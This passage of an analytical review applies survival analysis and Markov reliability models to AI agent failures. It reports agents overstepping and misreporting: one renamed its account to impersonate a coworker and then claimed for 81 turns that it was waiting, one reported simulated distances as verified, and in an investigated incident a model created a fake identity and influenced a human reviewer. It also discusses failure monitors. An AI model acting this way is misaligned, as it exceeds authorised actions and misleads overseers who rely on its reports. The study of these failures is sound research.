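|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 60% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 51% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Khanal and colleagues concluded that success declines faster than it would if the hazard per step were constant. They treated a task of 30 to 120 minutes as about four short ones, so under a constant hazard its success rate would be the short-task rate raised to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 76 per cent of short tasks, so its expected success rate on the longer tasks was 33 per cent, but it achieved 22 per cent.

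Most of their own figures support the opposite conclusion. At that length, eight of the ten models did better than the fourth power of their short-task success rates would predict. Mistral 24B succeeded at 63 per cent of these tasks against a prediction of 30 per cent, and DeepSeek V3 at 85 per cent against 74. The mean over all models was 51 per cent, while the fourth power of the mean short-task rate is 34 per cent. These tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and using a sixth power would make the prediction even lower.

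Success therefore drops at first and then levels off. A falling hazard would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The study cannot distinguish the two because it did not hold difficulty fixed across groups, which contain different tasks. The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

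Khanal and colleagues also cite, as a sign that errors compound, that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first subtask rose from 1 per cent for the shortest tasks to 25 per cent for the longest. But a run that fails at the first subtask may have had a harder task. Some long runs may also have failed because they reached the limit of 120,000 input tokens or the limit on steps, which the paper gives as 50 in one place and 70 in another.

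### The same kind of step, repeated

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) came closer to holding difficulty fixed. It used four kinds of synthetic task that take between 2 and 32 steps, each depending on the ones before. In one, the agent keeps track of account balances through a series of operations. In another, it follows a hidden chain, inspecting each point to find the next. A program checks the answers exactly. Nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to DeepSeek-V3, produced 10,664 runs.

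Mittal fitted three shapes to each combination of model and task: a constant hazard per step, a sudden drop at some length, and a straight line. The constant hazard fitted best in 28 of 36 cases. Mittal did not test a hazard that rises or falls moderately, so the hazard may do so in many of those 28 cases.

The results for the hidden chain look less constant. Seven of the nine models solved every chain of two hops, and three of them also solved every chain of four. The published success rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from 15 runs. For these three models, the average hazard per hop is the fall in the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the number of hops:

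| Model | Success at 4, 8 and 16 hops | Hazard per hop, hops 5 to 8 | Hazard per hop, hops 9 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00, 0.20, 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00, 0.87, 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

None of the three models failed within four hops, and all of them failed often after that, so their hazard rose at least at the beginning. Their later results differ, but with 15 runs each this may be chance. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 hops (0.33) than at four (0.07), which is impossible for a survival function because it cannot increase.

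Mittal also argues that the hazard rises within individual runs, because the share of correct steps in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. However, a wrong balance at step 5 usually makes the balance at step 6 wrong as well, so this share does not measure the hazard of a first failure. Even a constant hazard of 0.05 per step, with no recovery from errors, would lower the share from 0.76 in the first third of a 30-step run to 0.27 in the last.

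Averages are misleading here too. Mittal puts the mean reliability per step at 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 for eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 0.02. The projection probably averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, in which case the few that hardly ever fail would keep the average up on long tasks. The projected rate falls only to 0.24 at a hundred steps, and such a slow decline is typical of a mixture.

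Fitting a hazard directly to the steps of a run does not remove the problem either. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, each run contributes one observation per step until the agent makes its first claim or reaches step 20. If runs differ in ways the model leaves out, those most likely to make a claim drop out first, and the estimated hazard falls, as in the example with easy and hard tasks.

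Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points and running each version many times, which would avoid most of these difficulties. The repeated runs would show how much tasks differ, and the shorter versions would show how the hazard changes within one task. Mittal's hidden chain already has half of this design, the shorter versions, because the first four hops of a 16-hop chain are themselves a four-hop task.

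## What in an agent's context and environment changes its chance of failing?

In the tank example, temperature belongs in the equations because an engineer can measure it at any moment of a run, and because heating the water while changing nothing else makes the pumps fail sooner. An equivalent quantity for AI agents would have to meet both conditions. METR's repeated runs provide evidence about whether an agent's hazard rises during a task, but not about what makes it rise.

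The second condition is harder to check. An agent that struggles with a task tries more things and writes more text, so long contexts go together with failure even if length does no harm. Testing the effect of length requires lengthening the context while keeping the task the same. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on the agent's earlier errors, the length of its context and the loss of part of that context, though mostly with artificial tasks and with models that are small or no longer current. The evidence on files, websites and other agents comes mainly from records of failed runs.

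### Earlier errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Although the turns did not get harder, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, and single-turn accuracy declined as the run continued.

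A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 47, and the next number is 5, then 52 is correct. The decline therefore consists of new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong while keeping the history the same length, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

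Self-conditioning cannot change the hazard of a task that a single error ruins, because any run still in progress has had no errors. It matters when a task can survive an error, as the tank survives the loss of its main pump. Suppose a task has 50 steps and fails at the second error, and the error rate starts at 0.01 per step. The chance of failure is 0.09 if the rate stays constant and 0.26 if it jumps to 0.05 after the first error. The chance of at least one error is 0.39 in both cases.

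With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations: the training of reasoning models rewards success more than likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the context. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Most current agents reason before they act, so the reasoning-mode result is the better guide to them, but it covers only one family of models on an addition task.

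Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 48 per cent on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) and 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) resembled self-conditioning. In one failure, the agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, and repetition in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since an agent with an impossible task also repeats itself.

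A past error can do harm without making new errors more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, process a ledger of up to 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy out a code, add two numbers, and report any code that had appeared before. At about step 100, Serval edited the model's last answer to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number, and 16 to 20 steps later the count was still ten too high. When a line before each message stated the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the uncorrected runs would have made no further mistakes. The wrong count is more like a stuck valve, which is a lasting fault, than a rise in temperature, which can make new failures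 more likely.

### One unusual action after another

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for a similar effect in real tool use. The data are 7,003 runs of Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that use software such as calendars, online shops and databases. Each of 22 models attempted every task three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Comparing runs within each combination holds the model and the task fixed.

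For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool counted as off-path. The probability that the next call was off-path was 22.7 percentage points higher after an off-path call than after an on-path one, which more than doubled the usual rate.

Lee interprets this as drift that reinforces itself. But nobody inserted off-path calls to see what followed, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong answers. An agent that has settled on a different approach will make several unusual calls in a row, which would make the figure high even if no call influenced the next. An off-path call is also not necessarily a mistake.

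If each call depended only on the one before it, the 22.7-point difference would shrink to 5 points after two calls (0.227²) and to 1 point after three. An influence that fades so quickly could cause short detours, but it could not by itself carry a run steadily further from the path. Drift over a whole run would need a longer-lasting cause, such as a false belief or a changed file.

Successful runs stayed closer to the usual set of tools than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The difference was undetectable halfway through, barely significant at three quarters, and clear at the end. This fits gradual drift, but the measure also penalises a run for tools it never used, and a run that has already gone wrong may never reach the tools needed for the last part of the task. Lee reports that the overall difference remains after controlling for run length.

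### The length of the context

In the error-free histories of Sinha and colleagues' experiment, small models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while the largest barely declined. The effect of length also depends on the task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on contexts of roughly 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, with 30 trials per length. The model retrieved a fact from a fixed position perfectly at lengths up to 28,000 tokens. Its accuracy in finding the most common words fell to 90 per cent at that length, and its accuracy in following a variable through six changes fell to about 30 per cent by 16,000 tokens.

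Serval's ledger shows how a hazard can seem to rise with length. The hazard of an error in recognising duplicates went from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The increase came from repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, which could appear only late in the run, and from false alarms, which rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. Codes from 5 or 40 records back did not get harder to recognise, as the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The number of steps, the length of the context and the number of codes to remember all grew together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Earlier errors are probably not the explanation, because the hazard also rose among steps with no earlier error of any kind, from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, though that comparison rests on eight errors.

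Serval then added text before each message and left the records unchanged. Only the latest message carried the added text, so it did not build up in the history.

| Text before each message | Tokens in the context at step 100 | Runs with a wrong count | Median step of the first wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,861 | 0 of 20 | – |
| List of the codes seen so far | 6,250 | 20 of 20 | 18 |
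| Irrelevant prose and codes | 6,668 | 20 of 20 | 114 |

The number of tokens does not explain these results. The model miscounted much sooner with the list, which added about 390 tokens, than with the irrelevant text, which added about 810. Without either text, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, although the history held four times as many records at step 400 as at step 100. Errors in copying codes and adding numbers did not clearly change with either text.

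In a draft, Serval argued that the list's content caused the harm. A further experiment compared the list with one of the same form and length whose codes never appeared in the ledger. The count failed in 19 of 20 runs with each list. The hazard ratio was 0.91, with an interval from 0.34 to 2.5. That interval is too wide to show either a difference or equality, so Serval withdrew the argument.

Content did matter for repair. With the irrelevant text before every message, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. Adding a line with the exact count eliminated the failures, but with a neutral line of the same length, 19 runs had errors. The experimenter's program supplied the exact count, and a deployed agent would need another source for it. Serval also tested larger models on the ledger without added text. After step 173, the hazard of a duplicate error was 0.013 for the 8-billion-parameter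 model, 0.0016 for the 14-billion one and 0.0005 for the 32-billion one, so results on the smallest model are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a leading model.

Results from longer tasks also count against context length as the main cause, though they don't come from experiments on length. *ProgramDistill* (2026) gave nine models software tasks graded from 1 to 8 by "restoration depth". From depth 1 to depth 8, the average score fell from 83 to 23 per cent, while the median context per step grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth came by depth 4, but scores kept falling at greater depths. Among runs with contexts of similar length, deeper tasks also scored lower. Within a single task, runs with longer contexts did slightly better, if anything (a correlation of +0.11).

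The other result comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that agents run for more than 20 million tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model had some runs that broke down, for example after it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. Backlund and Petersson (2025), who introduced the benchmark in *Vending-Bench*, found no clear correlation between the breakdowns and when the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, became full. This argues against a sudden loss of memory as the trigger, but the hazard could still rise gradually as the window fills, or long afterwards because of something the agent forgot.

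### Losing part of the context

When the context grows too long, the scaffold has to cut it or replace it with a summary, which removes information.

Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length by presenting the same synthetic tasks in three ways. The agent received one instruction per turn with the full history, the same turns with only a carried-over state and the recent history, or all the instructions in a single message. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single message. The full-history and single-message rates are statistically indistinguishable. At these rates, an agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of two-step tasks would succeed on 41 per cent of 32-step tasks with the full history and 20 per cent with the shortened history.

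Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context. The results do show that a shorter context is not automatically safer. But shortening the context also changed the information available, so the comparison cannot show that length is harmless. The models tested are also mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B. The fewer turns they kept, the longer the model added correctly. In their task, the model needs only the latest total from the past, so cutting the history removes old errors and nothing useful. They warn that the method does not suit tasks that depend on much earlier information.

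Agents fail more often when their history is cut, even if they can look the information up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) kept the model, its instructions and its tools fixed and varied only how much of the history the agent could see. The tasks came from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps whose data stay available for new queries. The pass rate fell as the permitted context shrank. It fell much more on tasks that took more steps when the agent could see its full history, even when the software summarized text instead of deleting it.

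*T1* (2026) describes a training run in which mismatched length settings accidentally caused 98.3 per cent of attempts to summarise the history to fail, leaving the agents with a short fragment of what they had done. They repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. This could become a feedback loop like the tank's, because losing context makes the run longer, and a longer run forces the software to cut the context again. AppWorld and T1 each show part of this loop, but no experiment has yet followed all of it in a single run.

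### Files, messages and other agents

An agent can also change its surroundings in ways that make failure more likely. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Alex in the company chat, and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The account would still have had the wrong name if the agent had restarted with a clean context.

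To see how often errors like this last, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They used Claude, an AI model, to trace each failure back to the earliest fault that contributed to it. A separate instance read each run according to written rules, and no people have yet checked how reliable its labels are. For 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive. The fault Claude identified was within one step of it in 52 of these runs. Overall, Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.

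| Finding in the 95 failed runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Median position of the original fault | 0.18 of the way through the run |
| Faults that were wrong decisions despite adequate information | 42% |
| Faults that were invented facts or results | 26% |
| Runs containing evidence against the error before the failure | 68 |
| Runs in which an agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| Runs in which an agent, tool or check flagged a problem | 29 |
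| Runs in which a response fully removed the error | 0 |

In 41 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent verifying distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents changed their plan, they typically chose a different next action but kept the false belief, so the same loop recurred in another form.

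False beliefs therefore look like a better candidate state variable than context length, since they persist, affect later actions and pass between agents. In ten runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or different task, and the agents who did the work never saw the real question. But false beliefs are harder to measure than a physical variable such as temperature. The AI model found these faults by reading complete runs already known to have failed. Successful runs might contain as many false beliefs and as much ignored evidence, so we cannot tell from the study how much either raises the hazard.

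The early position of the faults doesn't measure the hazard either, because faults make runs longer. If runs had a fixed length and a constant hazard that left half of them without faults, the median first fault in the other half would come 0.42 of the way through. A median of 0.18 would need a constant hazard so high that only one run in 40 had no faults, which suggests that the hazard is highest at the start. But a fault at step 10 of a job that should take 20 steps has a position of 0.5 if the agent stops on time, and 0.18 if it keeps looping until step 55.

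The runs give little evidence about changes in the outside world, because they consist of question answering and programming in closed test environments. Only two faults began in files or outside services, and in 92 runs no action touched a system shared with others. One external cause turned up by chance. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in one of the two collections, the model provider's content filter blocked a call, and in 25 of these the scaffold then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Such runs count as agent failures in a success rate. Wang and colleagues found the blocked calls and substituted answers with a text search, so the finding doesn't depend on the AI model's labels.

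### Instructions and the behaviour of others

Survival methods can estimate the effect of several factors at once. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* did this with 84,540 runs of an experiment modelled on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take one marshmallow and end the run, or keep waiting for two at the end. The experiment varied the character the agent played, whether it saw what other agents were doing, and whether it had to question itself before acting.

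A regression models the hazard of taking the marshmallow, with a separate baseline for each step. A condition's odds ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of taking the marshmallow at any given step.

| Condition | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Child character | Adult | 8.65 |
| Elderly character | Adult | 5.60 |
| No age given | Adult | 0.90 |
| Likes marshmallows | Craves them | 0.45 |
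| No stated desire | Craves them | 0.24 |
| Must question itself | May question itself | 1.10 |
| Cannot see other agents | Can see them | 0.99 |

An adult character with a hazard of 0.01 at every step would wait until the end in 82 per cent of runs, and a child character with a hazard of 0.08 would do so in only 19 per cent. The instructions clearly matter, but it is debatable whether a model that plays a child who craves marshmallows and eats one has failed at anything. The character also stays the same throughout the run, so it is comparable to the make of the pump rather than the temperature of the water.

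Other agents' behaviour changes during a run, but being able to see it made no detectable difference on average. The regression records only whether an agent could see the others, not what they did. If watching others wait lowers the hazard and watching them eat raises it, the two effects could cancel out.

The pooled hazard was 6.2 per cent at the first step and averaged 0.7 per cent over the other 19. Frailty accounts for some of this fall. The shape of the hazard also differed between models. It was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had an early and a late peak for Llama 3.1 8B. These models are all older or small, so the shapes are of historical interest, but they show that a single baseline for all models can be misleading.

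### Unauthorised actions in long runs

All these experiments measure wrong answers, failed tasks or broken commitments. They do not show whether agents become more likely to do something unauthorised as their context grows. An agent might perform its task well for hours and then use a password without permission.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a study of an incident in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested several models for the kind of unsanctioned actions seen in the incident. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote much more reasoning than the others and hit its limit of a million tokens in 153 of 200 runs, before it had used up its turns. It created a fake identity in 54 runs and went on to influence a human reviewer in 11, while the other models' rates for these two stages were closer together. The investigators believe that its rates could be higher in longer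 runs in which the software summarises the context, but they did not test this.

In survival analysis, these runs are called censored, because the limit ended observation before the event could happen. Finding more unauthorised actions in longer runs would not show that a long context makes an agent more dangerous. With a constant hazard of 0.001 per step, 10 per cent of runs would include at least one such action within 100 steps, and 63 per cent within 1,000. Showing that the context matters would require comparing the hazard per step early and late in the run, among runs with no unauthorised action so far and with the same opportunities for one at both points.

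## Can the equations of dynamic reliability be written for an AI agent?

The equations can be written for an AI agent by replacing the process variables x with the agent's context and the configuration i with the condition of its files and tools. The Chapman-Kolmogorov equation then follows as before. Whether it predicts anything depends on assumptions that reactor engineers can mostly take for granted. Agents violate some of these assumptions and satisfy the others only approximately.

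### A small state that someone can measure

The heated tank has 64 configurations and two process variables, level and temperature, which gauges can show at any moment. An agent's complete state includes its whole context, which can exceed 100,000 tokens in long tasks, and every file, account and web page it can affect. Wang and colleagues define the state as the relevant condition of the agent and its environment, and say it is only partly observable.

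A possible fix is to replace the full state with a short description, such as which subtasks are finished, whether the last test passed and how many known errors remain. Software can keep this record outside the context. Wang and colleagues cite one system, LongHorizon-Harness, that does this and updates the record with facts it has checked against the environment. This works for anything a program can check, but the record would not show that the agent had misunderstood what the customer wants.

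### A known path between jumps

Between two failures, the tank's temperature follows an equation that an engineer can solve. An agent's behavior does not follow such an equation, because the model draws its next action at random from the probabilities it has computed, and websites and other agents respond in ways that no equation describes. Two runs with identical contexts can therefore diverge at the next step.

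One could drop the deterministic flow and treat every step as a random jump, which turns the process into a Markov chain. Alternatively, one could use simulation to estimate how the agent moves between states, as cell-to-cell mapping does for a plant. An experimenter would save an agent's context and environment at some point, restart it 20 times and count how many runs reach each state. Doing this from 50 saved points takes 1,000 partial runs for each model. The experimenter must also be able to restore the environment, which is possible for a test database but not for a sent email.

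The equations need a clock too, and agents have several. In the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", it took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but Wang and colleagues count only two changes to the outside world, the new name and a message to the wrong person. The choice of clock affects the hazard, because

hazard per token = hazard per step / tokens per step.

Suppose an agent's hazard is 0.01 at every step, and its steps lengthen from 500 tokens at step 1 to 1,500 by step 100. Its hazard per 1,000 tokens then falls from 0.02 to 0.007, so the agent seems to improve when time is measured in tokens, even though its hazard per step is constant.

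Human time does not work here because it is set for the task as a whole and does not advance during a run. Counting steps is also a problem, because failures make runs longer. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. The best choice is probably to count opportunities for the failure in question, such as the agent's writes to a shared system if the concern is unauthorised changes to it.

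### A rate that is a function of the state

Engineers can measure how heat alone affects a pump, and they have physical reasons to expect a smooth curve. There is no comparable theory for agents, and much of the data comes from observing runs rather than intervening in them. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a programming agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. The drop suggests that the success rate depends on the agent's state, but edits that fail once are probably harder to begin with, so part of the drop may be frailty.

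Analysts can fix this by changing one factor at random and fitting a formula with a few coefficients, much as they assume that a pump's failure rate doubles with every 10 °C rise in temperature. Some of the experiments on earlier errors and context length already change one factor at random. But a coefficient measured on running totals doesn't predict debugging well, so analysts would have to estimate the formula again for each kind of work.

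### The Markov property

For the warming tank, temperature and configuration are enough to determine the probabilities of everything that follows. An agent's full context is nearly enough too, because the model computes the probabilities of its next action from that text and has no other memory of the run. The exceptions are influences outside both the context and the environment, such as a counter inside the scaffold or text that the scaffold has removed and may later put back.

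The problem is the number of states, as it was for a plant model whose state includes its full history. If each step had only ten plausible results, there would be ten billion possible contexts after ten steps, too many to estimate a failure rate for each.

A shorter description makes it possible to estimate rates but may break the Markov property. For example, if two agents have just seen a test fail, and one knows the cause while the other is convinced of a wrong one, "last test failed" fits both equally well. The usual remedy of adding variables applies here too, and an analyst can use data to check whether a longer memory improves the predictions.

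### A boundary that defines failure

The feedwater controller fails if the water rises more than 30 inches above its set level. Wang and colleagues propose a counterpart for agents, a task specification that lists the required outcome, the conditions that must hold throughout, the authorised actions and a budget. For the agent that needed to reach Alex Turner, the required outcome was a copy of some code and a running server, and the authorised actions did not include changing user accounts. Renaming the account therefore violated the specification immediately, and completing the task later would not have undone the violation.

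Many benchmarks check only the outcome. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, wrote five rules for agents that handle orders in a simulated shop. One rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to the owner's gift card. Of the 265 runs the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. The rules came from inspecting failed runs, so they may not cover every violation.

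A plant keeps running until something fails, whereas an agent's run also ends when it succeeds. Suppose that at each step an agent fails with probability 0.01 and completes the task with probability 0.04, so that one run in five ends in failure. An analyst who treats completed runs as censored, as if they might still have failed later, gets a failure probability of 0.63 by step 100. Wang and colleagues recommend treating completion as a competing way for the run to end, which gives the correct probability, 0.20.

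### Rates that stay the same between runs and versions

The same type of pump may be used in many plants for decades, so analysts can pool the records. Agents do not stay the same for long, because developers change the model, scaffold or instructions. If a serious failure happens in one run in 1,000, observing 100 such failures takes about 100,000 runs, and the data may be out of date once the next version is released. An agent's tasks also vary more than a pump's, which are much the same every day.

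An analyst could keep the structure of the model and re-estimate only the rates for each version, using the old rates as a starting guess with wide uncertainty. This assumes that a new version fails in the same ways as the old one, only more or less often.

### Fitting a Markov chain to records of runs

TraceToChain, a program presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), applies several of these repairs at once. It has no flow and no process variables. It works from traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs, as follows:

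1. Describe each step by a few features, such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code.
2. Group similar steps into clusters. Each cluster becomes a working state, such as "plan" or "tool call", and two final states represent success and failure.
3. Count the moves between states. If state i occurred cᵢ times and state j followed it cᵢⱼ times, the estimated probability of that move is (cᵢⱼ + 1)/(cᵢ + m + 2), where m is the number of working states.
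4. Check whether a Markov chain suits the traces, and calculate uncertainty intervals for the probabilities.

Adding 1 to each count keeps the chain from treating a move as impossible merely because it is absent from the traces. But with five working states, a failure that never followed a given state in 1,000 visits still gets a probability of 1/1,007. The estimate for a failure rarer than about one in 1,000 therefore mostly reflects the added 1.

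Write Q for the table of probabilities of moving between working states, and r for the list of probabilities of going from each working state straight to success. The probability of success within d steps is then the entry for the starting state in

(I − Qᵈ)(I − Q)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. With a single working state, this is easy to do by hand. Suppose the agent continues with probability 0.85, succeeds with probability 0.10 and fails with probability 0.05. Then (I − Q)⁻¹ is 1/0.15, or 6.7, the average number of steps in a run. The agent eventually succeeds with probability 0.67, and it does so within ten steps with probability 0.54.

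The same quantities can be used to estimate the effect of a small change to the agent. If a fallback tool shifted 0.02 of probability from failure to continuing, the probability of eventual success would rise to 0.77. The paper's approximation for small changes gives 0.76. An engineer could use this approximation to decide which changes to put through a new round of testing.

TraceToChain checks the Markov assumption in two ways. The first compares a chain whose next state depends only on the present state with one whose next state also depends on the state before it. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters. The second compares the predicted and observed distributions of the time to success. On 15 artificial datasets generated by processes whose next state depended on the last two states, the first check rejected the Markov assumption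 every time, while the second never rejected it.

For the main test, the researchers generated 400 synthetic traces for each of seven frameworks named after existing agent designs and benchmarks, among them ReAct, Toolformer and AutoGPT. For each framework, they fitted the chain to half of the traces and predicted the other half. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never more than 0.053 from the observed share, and the predicted and observed distributions of success times never differed detectably. With 200 test traces, chance alone produces a typical error of about 0.035 where the probability of success is near one half, so the agreement is about as close as one could hope for.

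But the traces came from a Markov chain, so the test shows only that the program can recover such a chain from noisy descriptions of its steps. It provides no evidence that real agents behave like one, and the paper acknowledges this limit. Public records from benchmarks such as SWE-bench would need consistent descriptions of each step before anyone could repeat the test on them.

Even on real traces, the checks could miss the kind of memory that matters most here, because comparing one step of memory with two can fail to detect the effect of an error that goes unnoticed for 30 steps. When a chain fails its checks, the paper suggests next trying semi-Markov models and hidden Markov models, in which the true state is not directly visible.

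### Estimating the risk from a partial run

PrefixGuard starts from real runs rather than modeling the whole process. After each step, it estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within the next H steps, where the user chooses H. For a plant, the backward equation gives this probability as 1 − R(x, i, t).

The program turns each step into a short structured record, assigns it to one of 16 or 32 event types, and passes the events to a small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the history in 16 or 32 numbers. Huang and colleagues trained it using only the final verdict on each run. A partial run counted as a warning case if the run failed within the next H steps.

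They tested it on four benchmarks, with runs from 39 AI models. In all 24 combinations of benchmark and H, it ranked partial runs by risk better than older methods for monitoring logs. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on about 10 per cent of successful runs, it flagged 56 to 93 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark.

Huang and colleagues also built a finite automaton from the same events, which is a small set of states with fixed rules for moving between them. On average it had between 5 and 32 states, depending on the benchmark, and kept 91 per cent of the network's ranking score. Two histories share a state if their observed failure rates are close and stay close after every possible next event. This is similar to grouping temperatures into cells, and the condition on next events is a version of the Markov property.

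The rule for "close" is looser when data are scarce. Two histories with 100 examples each can share a state even if their failure rates differ by up to 0.27. With 1,000 examples each, the limit is 0.09. A small automaton is therefore partly a sign of limited data.

One of the states shows what the grouping can hide. Runs in that state had a probability of 0.138 of failing within three steps. Huang and colleagues then added a rule that an agent must read some information between any two changes it makes:

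| History of runs in the same state | Visits | Failure within three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has read since its last change | 283 | 0.098 |
| Agent has not yet read since its last change | 53 | 0.158 |
| Agent has already broken the rule | 69 | 0.308 |

The risks differ by a factor of three, which would correspond to 16 °C in the warming tank. A cell that wide would be too coarse for the tank. Adding one variable noticeably improved the automaton's ranking of risks.

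The network's memory of the order of events mattered less. Huang and colleagues compared the network with a predictor that pooled the steps and kept no running state. The network did slightly better on two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two. For these agents, which events had occurred may matter more than their order. If so, the state would be easier to describe.

A good ranking is not a hazard rate, however. Huang and colleagues have not tested the monitor on tasks and agents outside its training data. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of other failure predictors in which almost every comparison behind the reported score was between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, those predictors performed close to chance when comparing runs of the same task. If PrefixGuard also identifies hard tasks from their text, part of its success comes from frailty rather than from anything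 that changes during the run.

### Three states with constant rates

Some researchers have instead written down a chain and assumed its rates. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) did this for agents under attack in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, with states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. In their example of a warehouse robot with a corrupted sensor, the probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 0.77 without safety controls and 0.51 with them. The final risk score of 2,563,283 has no unit, and they warn against reading it as an absolute figure because the inputs are default values.

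Wang and colleagues give a much smaller, more instructive chain in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05. A contaminated run may also recover, with a probability we first set to zero. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration.

Without recovery, the probability that a run has not failed after N steps is

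S(N) = 2.5 × 0.97ᴺ − 1.5 × 0.95ᴺ.

| Steps completed | Runs that have not failed | Share of these contaminated | Hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.028 |

Every rate in the chain is constant, but the marginal hazard rises from zero towards 0.03. Clean runs cannot fail at the next step and contaminated runs fail with probability 0.05, so the hazard is 0.05 times the share of contaminated runs, which settles at 60 per cent. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the marginal hazard fell although no run became safer. Here, an observer who cannot see the contamination would conclude that the agent is getting worse at its work, although it makes new mistakes at the same rate throughout.

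The accumulated hazard grows by a factor of 2.6 between step 50 and step 100, as it would on a Weibull curve with k = 1.4. Hidden errors alone could therefore produce a rising hazard like the one Zhao inferred from repeated runs. Zhao's best estimates of k for the strongest models were higher, between 2.3 and 4.2, but they refer to human time and have wide intervals.

Recovery changes the picture more than anything else:

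| Recovery rate per step | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 |
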